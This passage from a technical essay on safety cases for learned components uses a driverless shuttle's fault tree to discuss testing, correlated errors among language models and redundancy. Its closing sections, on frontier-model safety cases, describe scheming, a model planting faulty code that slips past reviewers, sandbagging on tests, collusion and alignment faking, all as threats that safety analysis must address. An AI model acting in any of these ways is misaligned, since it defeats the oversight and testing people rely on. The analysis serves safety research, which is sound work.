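The remedy is to count people instead of frames. Each demand then contributes one result, a miss or a detection, however many pictures the camera took. Dong and colleagues instead count only the frame in which an object first appears, so that they can treat the images as independent. This makes the statistics easier, but a shuttle can brake for a person it first detects in the third frame, so its developer would still need to know how misses in successive frames are correlated. Burton suggests a limit on successive errors as a separate safety requirement, alongside the average error rate.

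### How many tests are enough

About 3,000 representative demands without a miss would support the figure of 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence. The same arithmetic applies to the nuclear strong links, but testing a detector on recorded images destroys nothing, so 3,000 tests are practical. Obtaining representative demands is the difficult part. A hundred frames of each of 30 people, for example, would give 3,000 images but only 30 demands.

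If the detector does miss somebody, the developer can continue testing, but needs more demands to support the same figure.

| Misses in the test | Demands needed to support 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

A detector with a true miss rate of 0.001 has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 demands without a miss. If its miss rate is 0.0001, the chance rises to about 74 per cent. A developer who wants a good chance of passing such a test therefore needs a detector considerably better than the claim.

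A developer may also be tempted to keep testing new versions until one passes. Suppose the developer trains 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of 0.001, and gives each a fresh test of 3,000 demands. The chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. If the safety case reports only the successful test, the reader will take it for strong evidence. The number of versions tested is therefore an assumption that belongs in the register. Reusing the same test images for every version is no better, because the developer gradually selects versions that happen to do well on those images.

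Every retrained version needs its own test. A fleet that meets a million demands a year encounters 3,000 in about a day. Measuring joint misses with the lidar detector takes 330,000 demands, or about four months, so a developer who retrains every quarter would never finish measuring one version before the next replaced it.

Lower failure rates are far harder to demonstrate by testing. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that software fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody can establish such rates by testing. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-high Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They showed that, without other information, a program that has run for a given time without failing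 has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Any much stronger claim relies on what the engineer believed before the test. For ordinary software, that belief might come from a clear specification and readable code, neither of which a neural network has.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was as safe as American drivers. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles the company's driverless taxis had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. Road data are much better evidence of whether people get hurt than any fault tree, but they describe whole vehicles over a long period, so an analyst cannot extract from them the miss rate of one camera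 model.

### A reliability model for classifiers

Dong and colleagues try to get more out of each test. Their method applies to classifiers, which assign an input to a category, and estimates the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x is a possible input, I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the operational profile as a probability density. This is the day-and-night average again, with infinitely many situations instead of two. To calculate it, they divide the inputs into m small cells and add up the results:

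λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

where Opᵢ is the chance that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the chance that the classifier gets an input from that cell wrong. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the size of the cells. The analyst finds the smallest distance between two data points with different labels and makes the cells smaller than that, so that everything in a cell should have the same correct label.
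2. Estimate the operational profile. A method called kernel density estimation spreads each recorded data point into a smooth hump and adds the humps together, which shows roughly how often inputs fall in each cell.
3. Test each cell. The analyst draws random inputs from the cell and counts the errors. Recorded data in the cell supply the correct label. If the cell is empty, a majority vote of the classifier's own answers supplies it. If the cell contains conflicting labels, the analyst counts every input in it as an error.
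4. Combine the cells. The analyst multiplies, adds, and carries the uncertainty of the estimates through to an upper confidence bound on λ.

In a demonstration with points on a square, Dong and colleagues used 62,500 cells and estimated λ at 0.0049. In an ordinary test, the same classifier got 1.8 per cent of points wrong, nearly four times the estimate. One possible reason is the vote in step 3. If the classifier is consistently wrong about an empty cell, the vote gives that cell the wrong label, and the calculation counts no error there.

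They also give a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899, barely above the estimate. Their formula uses the square root of the variance, so the bound should be about 0.0088. The printed bound would be right if 0.000004 were a standard deviation. A reader who copied the printed bound into a fault tree might be far too confident.

Photographs have too many possible values for this kind of grid. Each underwater picture in one of Dong and colleagues' case studies consists of 196,608 numbers, so they use another neural network to compress each picture to eight numbers, estimate the profile from those, and test a sample of small regions around recorded pictures. The figure for the model being assessed therefore depends partly on the network that compresses the pictures.

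They state seven assumptions openly, which makes the method easy to audit. The table combines two of them and applies them to the shuttle.

| Assumption | How it could fail for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Pictures with different correct labels are a known distance apart | A distant person in fog may differ from an empty road by a few faint pixels. |
| The recorded data match the operational profile | Developers often collect extra examples of rare situations to improve training. |
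| The classifier does better than chance in every cell | It may consistently miss people in wheelchairs. |
| All inputs within a cell are equally likely | Rain and shadows change pictures in patterns, not at random. |
| Estimates for different cells are independent | One gap in the data can affect many neighbouring cells. |
| With photographs, most of the uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of regions | The estimate of the profile may be a larger source of error. |

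The method can reverse the ranking of two models. Dong and colleagues trained two classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. One was trained in the ordinary way and misclassified 8.5 per cent of test pictures. The other was trained on pictures altered to provoke errors (adversarial training) and misclassified 16.3 per cent. The reliability model gives 31.5 per cent for the first and 9.7 per cent for the second, because it also counts errors on slightly altered pictures. The right figure for a fault tree depends on how often such alterations occur in use, which neither test measured.

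### From an underwater robot to its fault tree

The same project applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle in a water tank. A learned detector had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the cage where the vehicle docks. The analysts began with a hazard and operability study, in which experts ask what would happen if, for example, a value in the system were wrong or arrived too late. Among other things, they found that misclassifying an object could make the vehicle navigate erratically and come too close to equipment. They turned this chain of events into one branch of a fault tree, with misclassification as the basic event and the loss of a safe distance as the top event.

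A study of the whole vehicle can stop at "misclassification" without explaining why it happens. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues added two levels for the same project, one for how people develop the model and one for its inner workings. At the development level, they found causes such as wrong labels, missing data and deliberately contaminated training data. For the shuttle, analysis at this level could reveal that the people who drew boxes around pedestrians had skipped anyone partly hidden.

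Dong and colleagues report that their estimates of the detector's reliability stabilised as they tested more regions. Adversarial training reduced the estimated probability of misclassification for the underwater vehicle, but it also lowered the detector's average precision, a standard score from 0 to 1, from 0.92 to 0.85. The loss was much larger for a real wheeled robot that had to recognise traffic signs, whose score fell from 0.99 to 0.80 overall, and to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues warn that so large a drop may make the robot less reliable.

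The analysts also needed a limit for the top event to complete the fault tree. Dong and colleagues propose comparing the vehicle with human divers and remote operators, but acknowledge that data on how often people make such mistakes may be lacking. Their estimate covers only whether the detector names an object correctly. They leave the object's position, the timing of the detection and tracking to future work. A shuttle that recognises a pedestrian could still hit her if it places her five metres too far away.

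They also tried the method on CORONET, a medical tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with Covid-19. It uses 11 measurements per patient, far fewer values than a photograph contains. The method's estimate agreed with one from 100,000 random samples. This is good evidence that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but little evidence that they hold for the patients of a particular hospital.

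### Deficiencies in the tree

When the probability of a learned component's errors is this uncertain, an analyst may prefer to record their possible causes first. Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* presents the Component Fault and Deficiency Tree, which he and colleagues at Siemens have used for this purpose. It builds on component fault trees, in which each part of the system has its own small tree and passes failures to the next part through defined inputs and outputs. An engineer can therefore replace the camera's tree without redrawing the brake's.

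The fault tree gains a new kind of basic event, the deficiency, which combines a weakness of the component with the condition that triggers it. For the shuttle, the weakness might be that the training pictures contained few people in dark clothes, and the trigger might be that somebody in dark clothes crosses at night. Ordinary hardware failures remain in the same tree, so a minimal cut set can contain deficiencies, hardware failures, or both.

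Zeller describes a small rover that measures distances with ultrasonic sensors and detects pedestrians with a camera and a neural network. The analysts considered two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop, and looked for cut sets that nothing in the design prevented. Siemens has also used this kind of fault tree in safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless regional trains planned for 2022 to 2024, where the learned component detects obstacles on the track.

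These trees do not yet produce a probability because, as Zeller acknowledges, there is no agreed way to quantify deficiencies. The contribution of a single deficiency can still be estimated. If 10 per cent of demands occur at night, "darkness" contributes 0.1 × 0.005, or 0.0005, to the camera's miss rate of 0.00068, so nearly three quarters of the misses occur in a tenth of the demands. But if the tree also had deficiencies for rain and dark clothes, some misses would belong to all three, and adding the contributions would count those misses more than once. The total would also omit triggers that nobody has thought of.

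Even without numbers, the tree can improve an audit. A reviewer who sees "heavy rain" under both detectors knows where to look for joint misses. In the original tree, the two boxes labelled "detector misses" don't show this shared condition.

### Building the argument during development

A finished detector may have weaknesses that the developer can no longer trace, for instance because nobody recorded how the training images were chosen. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a method for building the safety case alongside the model. Each of its six stages has a template in Goal Structuring Notation and a list of the evidence to include in the template.

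| Stage | What the shuttle's developer would have to settle |
|---|---|
| Scope | What the camera detector does in the shuttle, on which routes, and which hazards it can contribute to |
| Requirements | What "detect a person" means for a learned model |
| Data | Which pictures the developer needs for training and testing, and why they are sufficient |
| Learning | Why the developer chose this type of model and this training procedure |
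| Verification | Whether the model meets its requirements on pictures that it did not train on |
| Deployment | Whether it still does so in the shuttle, with the actual camera and computer |

The requirements stage exposes many of these hidden assumptions. Burton notes that a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too superficial. The developer has to specify what counts as a pedestrian, the distance and degree of occlusion at which the detector must still find one, and how many consecutive misses the vehicle can tolerate. Once these are written down, a reviewer can see whether the figure of 0.001 refers to frames or to pedestrians.

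Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a detector for road signs. It could overlook a stop sign, confuse a 30 mph limit with a 60 mph one, or read a sign correctly but attach it to the wrong road. A car that stops on a motorway for a sign meant for the exit lane could cause a crash. How dangerous each error is depends on the vehicle and the road, so they insist that a safety claim about a model is valid only for a particular system and setting.

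They report that organisations have applied AMLAS in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace. This shows that engineers can use the method, but not that the systems they build with it have fewer accidents. AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed, and large language models are outside the authors' main focus. AMLAS also does not remove the limits on testing. A developer could complete all six stages carefully and still have too few night-time demands to support the figure in the fault tree.

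### Accidents in which no part fails

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the investigation of the Therac-25, has a more basic objection to fault trees. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that many accidents in complex systems come from unsafe interactions between parts that all work as intended. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. Most probably, the legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, and the software registered it as touchdown and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew the legs could produce such signals, and the software met its requirements.

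A learned component can cause an accident even when its output is accurate by the standard it learned. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a car that correctly measures its distance to a lane marking, but the marking is old and no longer applies, so the car drifts into the next lane. In another example, an unmanned aircraft that has learned to avoid collisions by banking left meets a piloted aircraft head-on. The pilot banks right, as the rules of the air require, so the two aircraft turn towards each other. A fault tree whose only basic event is "component makes an error" would miss this danger, and a lower error rate would not reduce it.

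A fatal crash in March 2018 involved both an inaccurate model and an unsafe interaction. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms. A fault tree with the event "detector misses a person" would have described this poorly, because the car had detected something all along.

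Leveson's alternative is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, the method that Tetteh and colleagues' tool partly automates. For each command in the system, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous if the command did not come, came when it should not, came too early or too late, or stopped too soon. Asking the last of these questions about the shuttle's brake command leads to a new scenario. A person steps into the road, the shuttle starts to brake, and the person then passes behind a parked van. Both detectors correctly report that nobody is visible, and the software releases the brake just before the person reappears.

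The shuttle's fault tree does not represent this. As with lost stop commands, one such collision in 100,000 demands would make the claim false.

However, the method gives no probabilities, so it cannot show whether the shuttle meets its limit. It can also produce a long list of scenarios without ranking them by importance. Leveson distrusts probabilities for software and human decisions, and the Therac-25 figure of 10⁻¹¹ supports her view. But some of the quantities are measurable. The shuttle's operator can count how often people disappear behind parked vehicles, and the developer can test what happens if the shuttle keeps braking for two more seconds.

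Using both methods is therefore more sensible than choosing between them. Smith and colleagues likewise intend their categories to complement the usual failure analysis. The order matters because a fault tree can include only events that somebody has thought of. If the developer looks for unsafe interactions first, design changes will eliminate some, and the analyst can add the rest to the tree with whatever data exist.

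## Several learned models as layers of protection

A developer who cannot show that one learned model is reliable enough may add another. The shuttle already has two detectors, and companies that use language models often have a second model check the first one's answers. The benefit depends on how often the models fail on the same cases, and researchers have recently measured this for language models.

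### What two models can share

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that AI systems may share when they write, protect and test the same software: the training data, the base model (a large model that developers adapt for different uses), the training procedure, the surrounding software, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Buying the systems from two companies removes only some of this overlap, since both companies may have trained their models on the same public data.

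The shuttle's detectors could have similar links. If the developer recorded all the training data in one city, the data for both detectors may include no one on a mobility scooter. If both networks have an architecture that reduces the scene to a coarse grid, both may miss a small child in the distance. People lying in the road are rare in any data set, so even if each detector's training data were recorded separately, both sets might include too few examples.

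The developer may also have used the camera detector to label the lidar recordings, because labelling laser points by hand is slow. Anybody the camera detector missed would then be labelled as empty road in the lidar detector's training data. The lidar detector would learn to ignore the people the camera detector misses, even though it is supposed to catch them.

Ghanem proposes a ratio for measuring the dependence between two models:

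ratio = second model's miss rate on the first model's mistakes / its miss rate on independently chosen cases

A ratio of 1 means that the models fail independently. The shuttle's lidar detector misses 0.1 per cent of people overall and must miss no more than 0.9 per cent of those the camera misses, so its ratio must not exceed 9. In the earlier example of hard situations, the ratio was 100.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

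Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used the published results of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A developer who used both as independent layers might get little more protection than from one alone.

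Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models with a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. CAPA is 0 for independent models and rises towards 1 as their answers become more alike. It also accounts for each model's confidence in each answer.

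Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues still found this after accounting for shared companies and architectures. Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. They found that question difficulty explained little of the trend, but they did not establish its cause.

Newer studies cover other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares numerical estimates. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) uses legal questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted how often every model in a large group, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same question.

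| Study | Models | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 349 | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42 per cent (13 by chance) |
| Kim and colleagues | 71 | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60 per cent (33 by chance) |
| Goel and colleagues | 130 | CAPA | Rises with accuracy |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | Correlation of forecasting errors | 0.77 (typically 0.1 to 0.3 for people) |
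| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 15 | Correlation of estimation errors | 0.60 to 0.83, depending on the method |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | Same wrong answer among models that fail | 87 per cent |
| Chen | 67 | All models wrong on the same mathematics problem | 5.2 per cent |

Chen's figure comes from 17 problems out of 330, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail together. In the study of numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the questions as possible errors of this kind, but removing them hardly changed the result.

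A developer could also make two layers look more independent by choosing an easier test format. Chen gave models 79 science questions in two formats. At least one model got each question right when the answers were multiple-choice, but all of the models failed on the same 10 questions when they had to write their own answers.

### From agreement to a joint miss rate

Most of these measures do not give the number a fault tree needs. The shuttle's detectors either report a person or do not, so whenever both are wrong, they are wrong in the same way. Kim and colleagues' measure would therefore be 100 per cent, however rarely both were wrong.

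CAPA is more useful here. If each detector misses 1 person in 1,000 and both miss 9 in a million, CAPA is about 0.008, so the shuttle's claim fails above that value. In Chen's tests of mathematics, programming and science, the average correlation between two models' errors was between 0.25 and 0.53. With a correlation of 0.25, the shuttle's detectors would both miss on about 250 demands in a million. Language models fail exam questions far more often than 1 time in 1,000, so these correlations should not be used directly in the shuttle's tree. But they make it hard to assume a value below 0.008 without evidence.

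Adding a third detector creates another problem, because the joint miss rates of pairs do not determine how often all three miss. Suppose both detectors in any pair miss 10 people in a million. All three might miss the same 10, or there might be nobody whom all three miss. Chen proves that the same problem arises for any group of three or more models. The developer therefore has to count the cases where every layer fails.

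### Voting and checking

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Over a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them. Changing the agent or the programming language did not remove the shared failures.

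A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131. However, one very poor program caused more than half of the single-program failures. The other 47 averaged about 173 each, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs written by twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the improvement it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently.

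A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. On the Colombian legal questions, the majority of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time and the best single model 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a user would not have known which one. The shuttle has an advantage because it can brake when either detector reports a person, though this causes more false alarms.

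Using one model to check another has similar limits. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers by 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent.

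A biased judge can therefore distort both the value of a basic event and the independence claim. Suppose the shuttle's developer has a third model mark the people in the test images, and it overlooks half of the people the camera detector misses. The test will show a miss rate of 0.0005 instead of 0.001. It will also record no joint miss when all three models overlook the same person. The safety case should therefore state who or what labelled the test data.

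### Mobileye's two subsystems

Mobileye, which develops automated driving systems, argues explicitly for redundancy. Its *True Redundancy* describes two development vehicles, one driving on cameras alone and the other on radar and lidar alone. The production vehicle combines both subsystems. Many other designs merge the data from all the sensors first, so each sensor fills gaps left by the others but might not be able to drive the car by itself.

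The argument multiplies the failure probabilities of the two subsystems. If each subsystem fails with probability p and they are independent, both fail at the same time with probability p² (*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, 2020).

Using several models is attractive mainly because it requires much less test data. According to *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), testing a complete system directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, or a year's driving by 3.3 million cars. If two independent subsystems each fail once in about 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that each subsystem is that reliable would take about 95,000 hours. Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* similarly cites tens of thousands of hours instead of millions.

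The formal model does not require perfect independence. It lets two subsystems fail together up to c times as often as independent ones would, so c plays the same role as Ghanem's ratio. For three subsystems that decide by majority, the bound is

P(dangerous miss) ≤ 3cp²

The 3 is the number of pairs of subsystems, since the failure of any pair is enough to make the system fail. Choosing a cautious value of c is better than silently assuming that it is 1. In the example with two subsystems, allowing for a c of 100 would require each subsystem to be ten times as reliable, which would lengthen the test of each to about 950,000 hours.

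However, no amount of separate testing can determine c. Confirming directly that both subsystems fail together less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of joint driving, the test the argument was meant to avoid. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) likewise argues that redundant neural networks need far less test data only if their errors are independent.

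Mobileye's subsystems use different sensors but, like the shuttle's detectors, they may still be prone to errors in the same situations. When Mobileye introduced prototypes with both subsystems, it described the design as "believed to deliver" a longer time between failures, which is not a measurement. The design does make measurement easier, because each subsystem produces its own description of the road and engineers can count how often both are wrong on the same trip.

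### Alignment techniques that fail under the same conditions

Independence also matters for alignment techniques, which are methods for getting an AI system to behave as people intend. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) begins with ten techniques that each fail with a probability of 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but still 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated.

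Dung and Mai then examine seven real or proposed techniques:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):** people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kinds of answer they prefer.
- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF):** another AI system gives the ratings, following written rules.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor provides the training labels for a stronger model.
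- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find internal signals associated with concepts such as honesty, and adjust them.
- **Scientist AI:** developers would build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result.

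They ask which of seven conditions could make each technique fail. Their table, rearranged by condition, gives the following overlaps.

| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to accept the cost or the loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
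| Models start pretending to be aligned early in development | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with one another | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
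| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven conditions, so using all three adds less protection than three independent techniques would. Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining these two, though nobody has yet shown that debate works as part of training a highly capable general system.

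The paper's text and table disagree in places. According to the text, iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but according to the table it is prone to neither. The text also lists extreme capabilities as a failure condition for Scientist AI, while the table has a question mark there. Counting the conditions in the text would raise the number that affect iterated amplification from two to four, which weakens the claim that it is among the techniques with the fewest failure conditions.

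A bigger limitation is that the table has no rates. A technique counts as vulnerable if the condition creates a "non-negligible chance" of failure. Suppose a condition has a 10 per cent chance of arising, and two techniques fail independently once it does. If each then has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the probability that the condition arises and both fail is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.025. If each has a 5 per cent chance, the probability is 0.00025, a hundred times lower, but the table would look the same. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. It lists shared causes to investigate, but it cannot supply a probability for an AND gate.

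### What a joint test costs

Confirming that the shuttle's two detectors miss together on fewer than 9 demands in a million takes about 330,000 joint trials without a joint miss. If one joint miss occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 530,000, and if two occur, it rises to about 700,000.

A satisfactory pair of detectors can easily fail such a test. If they are independent, they have a 72 per cent chance of getting through 330,000 trials without a joint miss. If they jointly miss 5 people in a million, which is still within the claim, the chance is only 19 per cent.

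The published studies of language models are far too small to support a claim like the shuttle's. Even if two models never failed together on the 12,032 questions in Kim and colleagues' larger comparison, this would show only that their joint failure rate was below about 250 in a million.

Labour can cost more than computing. Suppose a developer wants the shuttle's level of evidence for a language model and a second model that screens its answers. If a person needs one minute to judge each case, 330,000 cases take 5,500 hours, or about three years of full-time work. A third model could judge them much faster, but it might accept the same wrong answers as the first two.

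Trials drawn from ordinary use also provide little evidence about deliberate attacks, because an attacker searches for the rare case that defeats every layer. Ghanem notes that inputs designed to fool one model can also fool related models. The developer would need a separate test in which people try to defeat all the layers at once.

### Making failures less alike

Choosing models from different companies helps a little. In Kim and colleagues' data, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often than two from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other. In Chen's tests, the average error correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them on easier questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on harder ones. The study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between related and unrelated models. The effect was larger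 for generated programs. Votes among programs from a single model achieved less than 30 per cent of the gain expected if their errors were independent, compared with 43 or 44 per cent in Nogueira and colleagues' overall results.

Less is known about the effect of different training data, because outsiders rarely know what a company's model was trained on. Goel and colleagues offer indirect evidence from 12 pairs of models, in which the stronger model gained more from the weaker one's labels on tasks where their mistakes differed more. The shuttle's developer has more control over its training data than a buyer of language models does. It could record the lidar data in another city and have different people label it, though only a joint test would show how much this had helped.

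A human check is independent only if the person forms a view before seeing the model's output. If the software draws a box around every pedestrian it detects, the shuttle's remote supervisor may pay less attention to people without a box. Showing the supervisor video without the boxes would reduce this dependence, but could make the work slower and more tiring.

A check without a learned component can differ more fundamentally from a learned model than a second learned model can. Ghanem argues that, for the kinds of fault they cover, fixed rules and formal proofs do not share a learned model's blind spots. On the shuttle, a radar rule could brake whenever anything solid was within stopping distance, whether or not it looked like a person. If both detectors missed the same 100 people in a million, as in the example of hard situations, the radar rule would have to catch more than 91 per cent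 of them to keep the shuttle within its limit.

To confirm this, the radar rule must detect 32 such people without a miss. Encountering that many on the road would take about 320,000 demands, nearly as many as the original joint test. But the rule responds to size, distance and reflected radio waves instead of appearance, so closed-track tests with dummies would be more convincing for it than for a learned detector. The rule would also stop the shuttle for empty cardboard boxes if they reflected enough of the signal, and it would still depend on the same brake.

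*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a design for automated vehicles in which a safety layer of this kind works beside a learned layer. The safety layer may take information from other learned functions, such as lane detection, if they are independent of the function it protects. The guarantee assumes that the safety layer and those other functions work correctly. If the shuttle's radar rule ignored objects outside the lane, an error in lane detection could make the rule ignore a person in the shuttle's path. The assumption register should therefore list everything that the rule takes from a learned model.

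## Safety cases for frontier AI models

The shuttle's developer might also use a language model to write the software that passes stop commands to the brake. If the model planted code that lost one command in 100,000, the shuttle would exceed its limit even with perfect detectors. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, can write such software. Several of their developers have published safety cases or promised to write them.

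These cases rarely contain a fault tree, but most of them share the logic of one. For a model to do serious harm, it must be able to do it, it must act against its training, and the safeguards around it must fail. That is an AND gate with three inputs:

P(harm) = P(able) × P(misbehaves, given able) × P(safeguards fail, given both)

If each of the three inputs has an invented probability of 0.1, multiplying them gives 0.001. The last input is the probability that the safeguards fail, and the analyst can easily get it wrong by testing them against a model that lacks the skill to plant the faulty code. A model with that skill is probably also better at getting the code past reviewers. If the safeguards failed half the time against such a model, the result would be 0.005, five times as high.

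The first two inputs also differ from a detector's miss rate. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so if one copy is able and inclined to sabotage code, the others probably are too. A value of 0.1 for either input represents the analyst's uncertainty about all the copies at once, and using more copies does not reduce that uncertainty.

*Safety Cases* (2024), an early framework by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, describes four kinds of safety argument. Inability, trustworthiness and control arguments each try to show that one input is small. In the fourth kind, the developer defers to an AI adviser that it has reason to trust, so the adviser then needs its own safety case.

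| Input to the AND gate | Argument that relies on it | What usually has no number |
|---|---|---|
| The model is able to cause the harm | Inability | How often tests overlook an ability that the model has |
| It acts against its training | Trustworthiness | How much its behaviour in use differs from its behaviour in tests |
| The safeguards fail | Control | The share of harmful actions they miss, and how many the model attempts |

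### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) presents an unusually explicit safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. DeepMind assumes that the model might be misaligned, which in effect sets the middle input to 1. This assumption is cautious, and it means that DeepMind does not have to prove anything about the model's aims.

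DeepMind then argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how people are using and overseeing it. DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by a team of six led by Stephen Barrett, a safety researcher, which took about four person-months and had little input from DeepMind. The reviewers commend DeepMind for publishing the argument and some of its weaknesses, but they could not establish what it covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they chose a threshold of roughly $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment"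 could have meant deployment within DeepMind alone or across the whole of Google, with some 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research.

The reviewers doubted the AND gate because severe harm may not require stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a bad software release caused the trading firm Knight Capital to place more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. Nobody had hidden anything in either case. Only the CrowdStrike crash counts as severe harm by the reviewers' definition, because Knight Capital's loss is below their threshold. Neither accident shows that Google's controls would fail. But DeepMind had claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm,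 and the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy to support this claim.

The reviewers judged the test results to be moderate evidence that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, and weak evidence that it would lack the same abilities in use. DeepMind had tested the language model alone, but the reviewers' diagram of a working system has eleven components, including memory, tools and the software that assembles the model's instructions. Some of these could supply what the model lacks, such as information about where it is running.

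The two sets of tests may also fail together. DeepMind's safety argument requires only that the model lack one of the two abilities. If each set had a 5 per cent chance of missing an ability the model has, and the errors were independent, both would be wrong 1 time in 400. But a model that recognised the tests and deliberately did badly, known as sandbagging, could defeat both sets at once, and the chance of both being wrong could then be as high as 5 per cent.

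### Four assumptions and their verdicts

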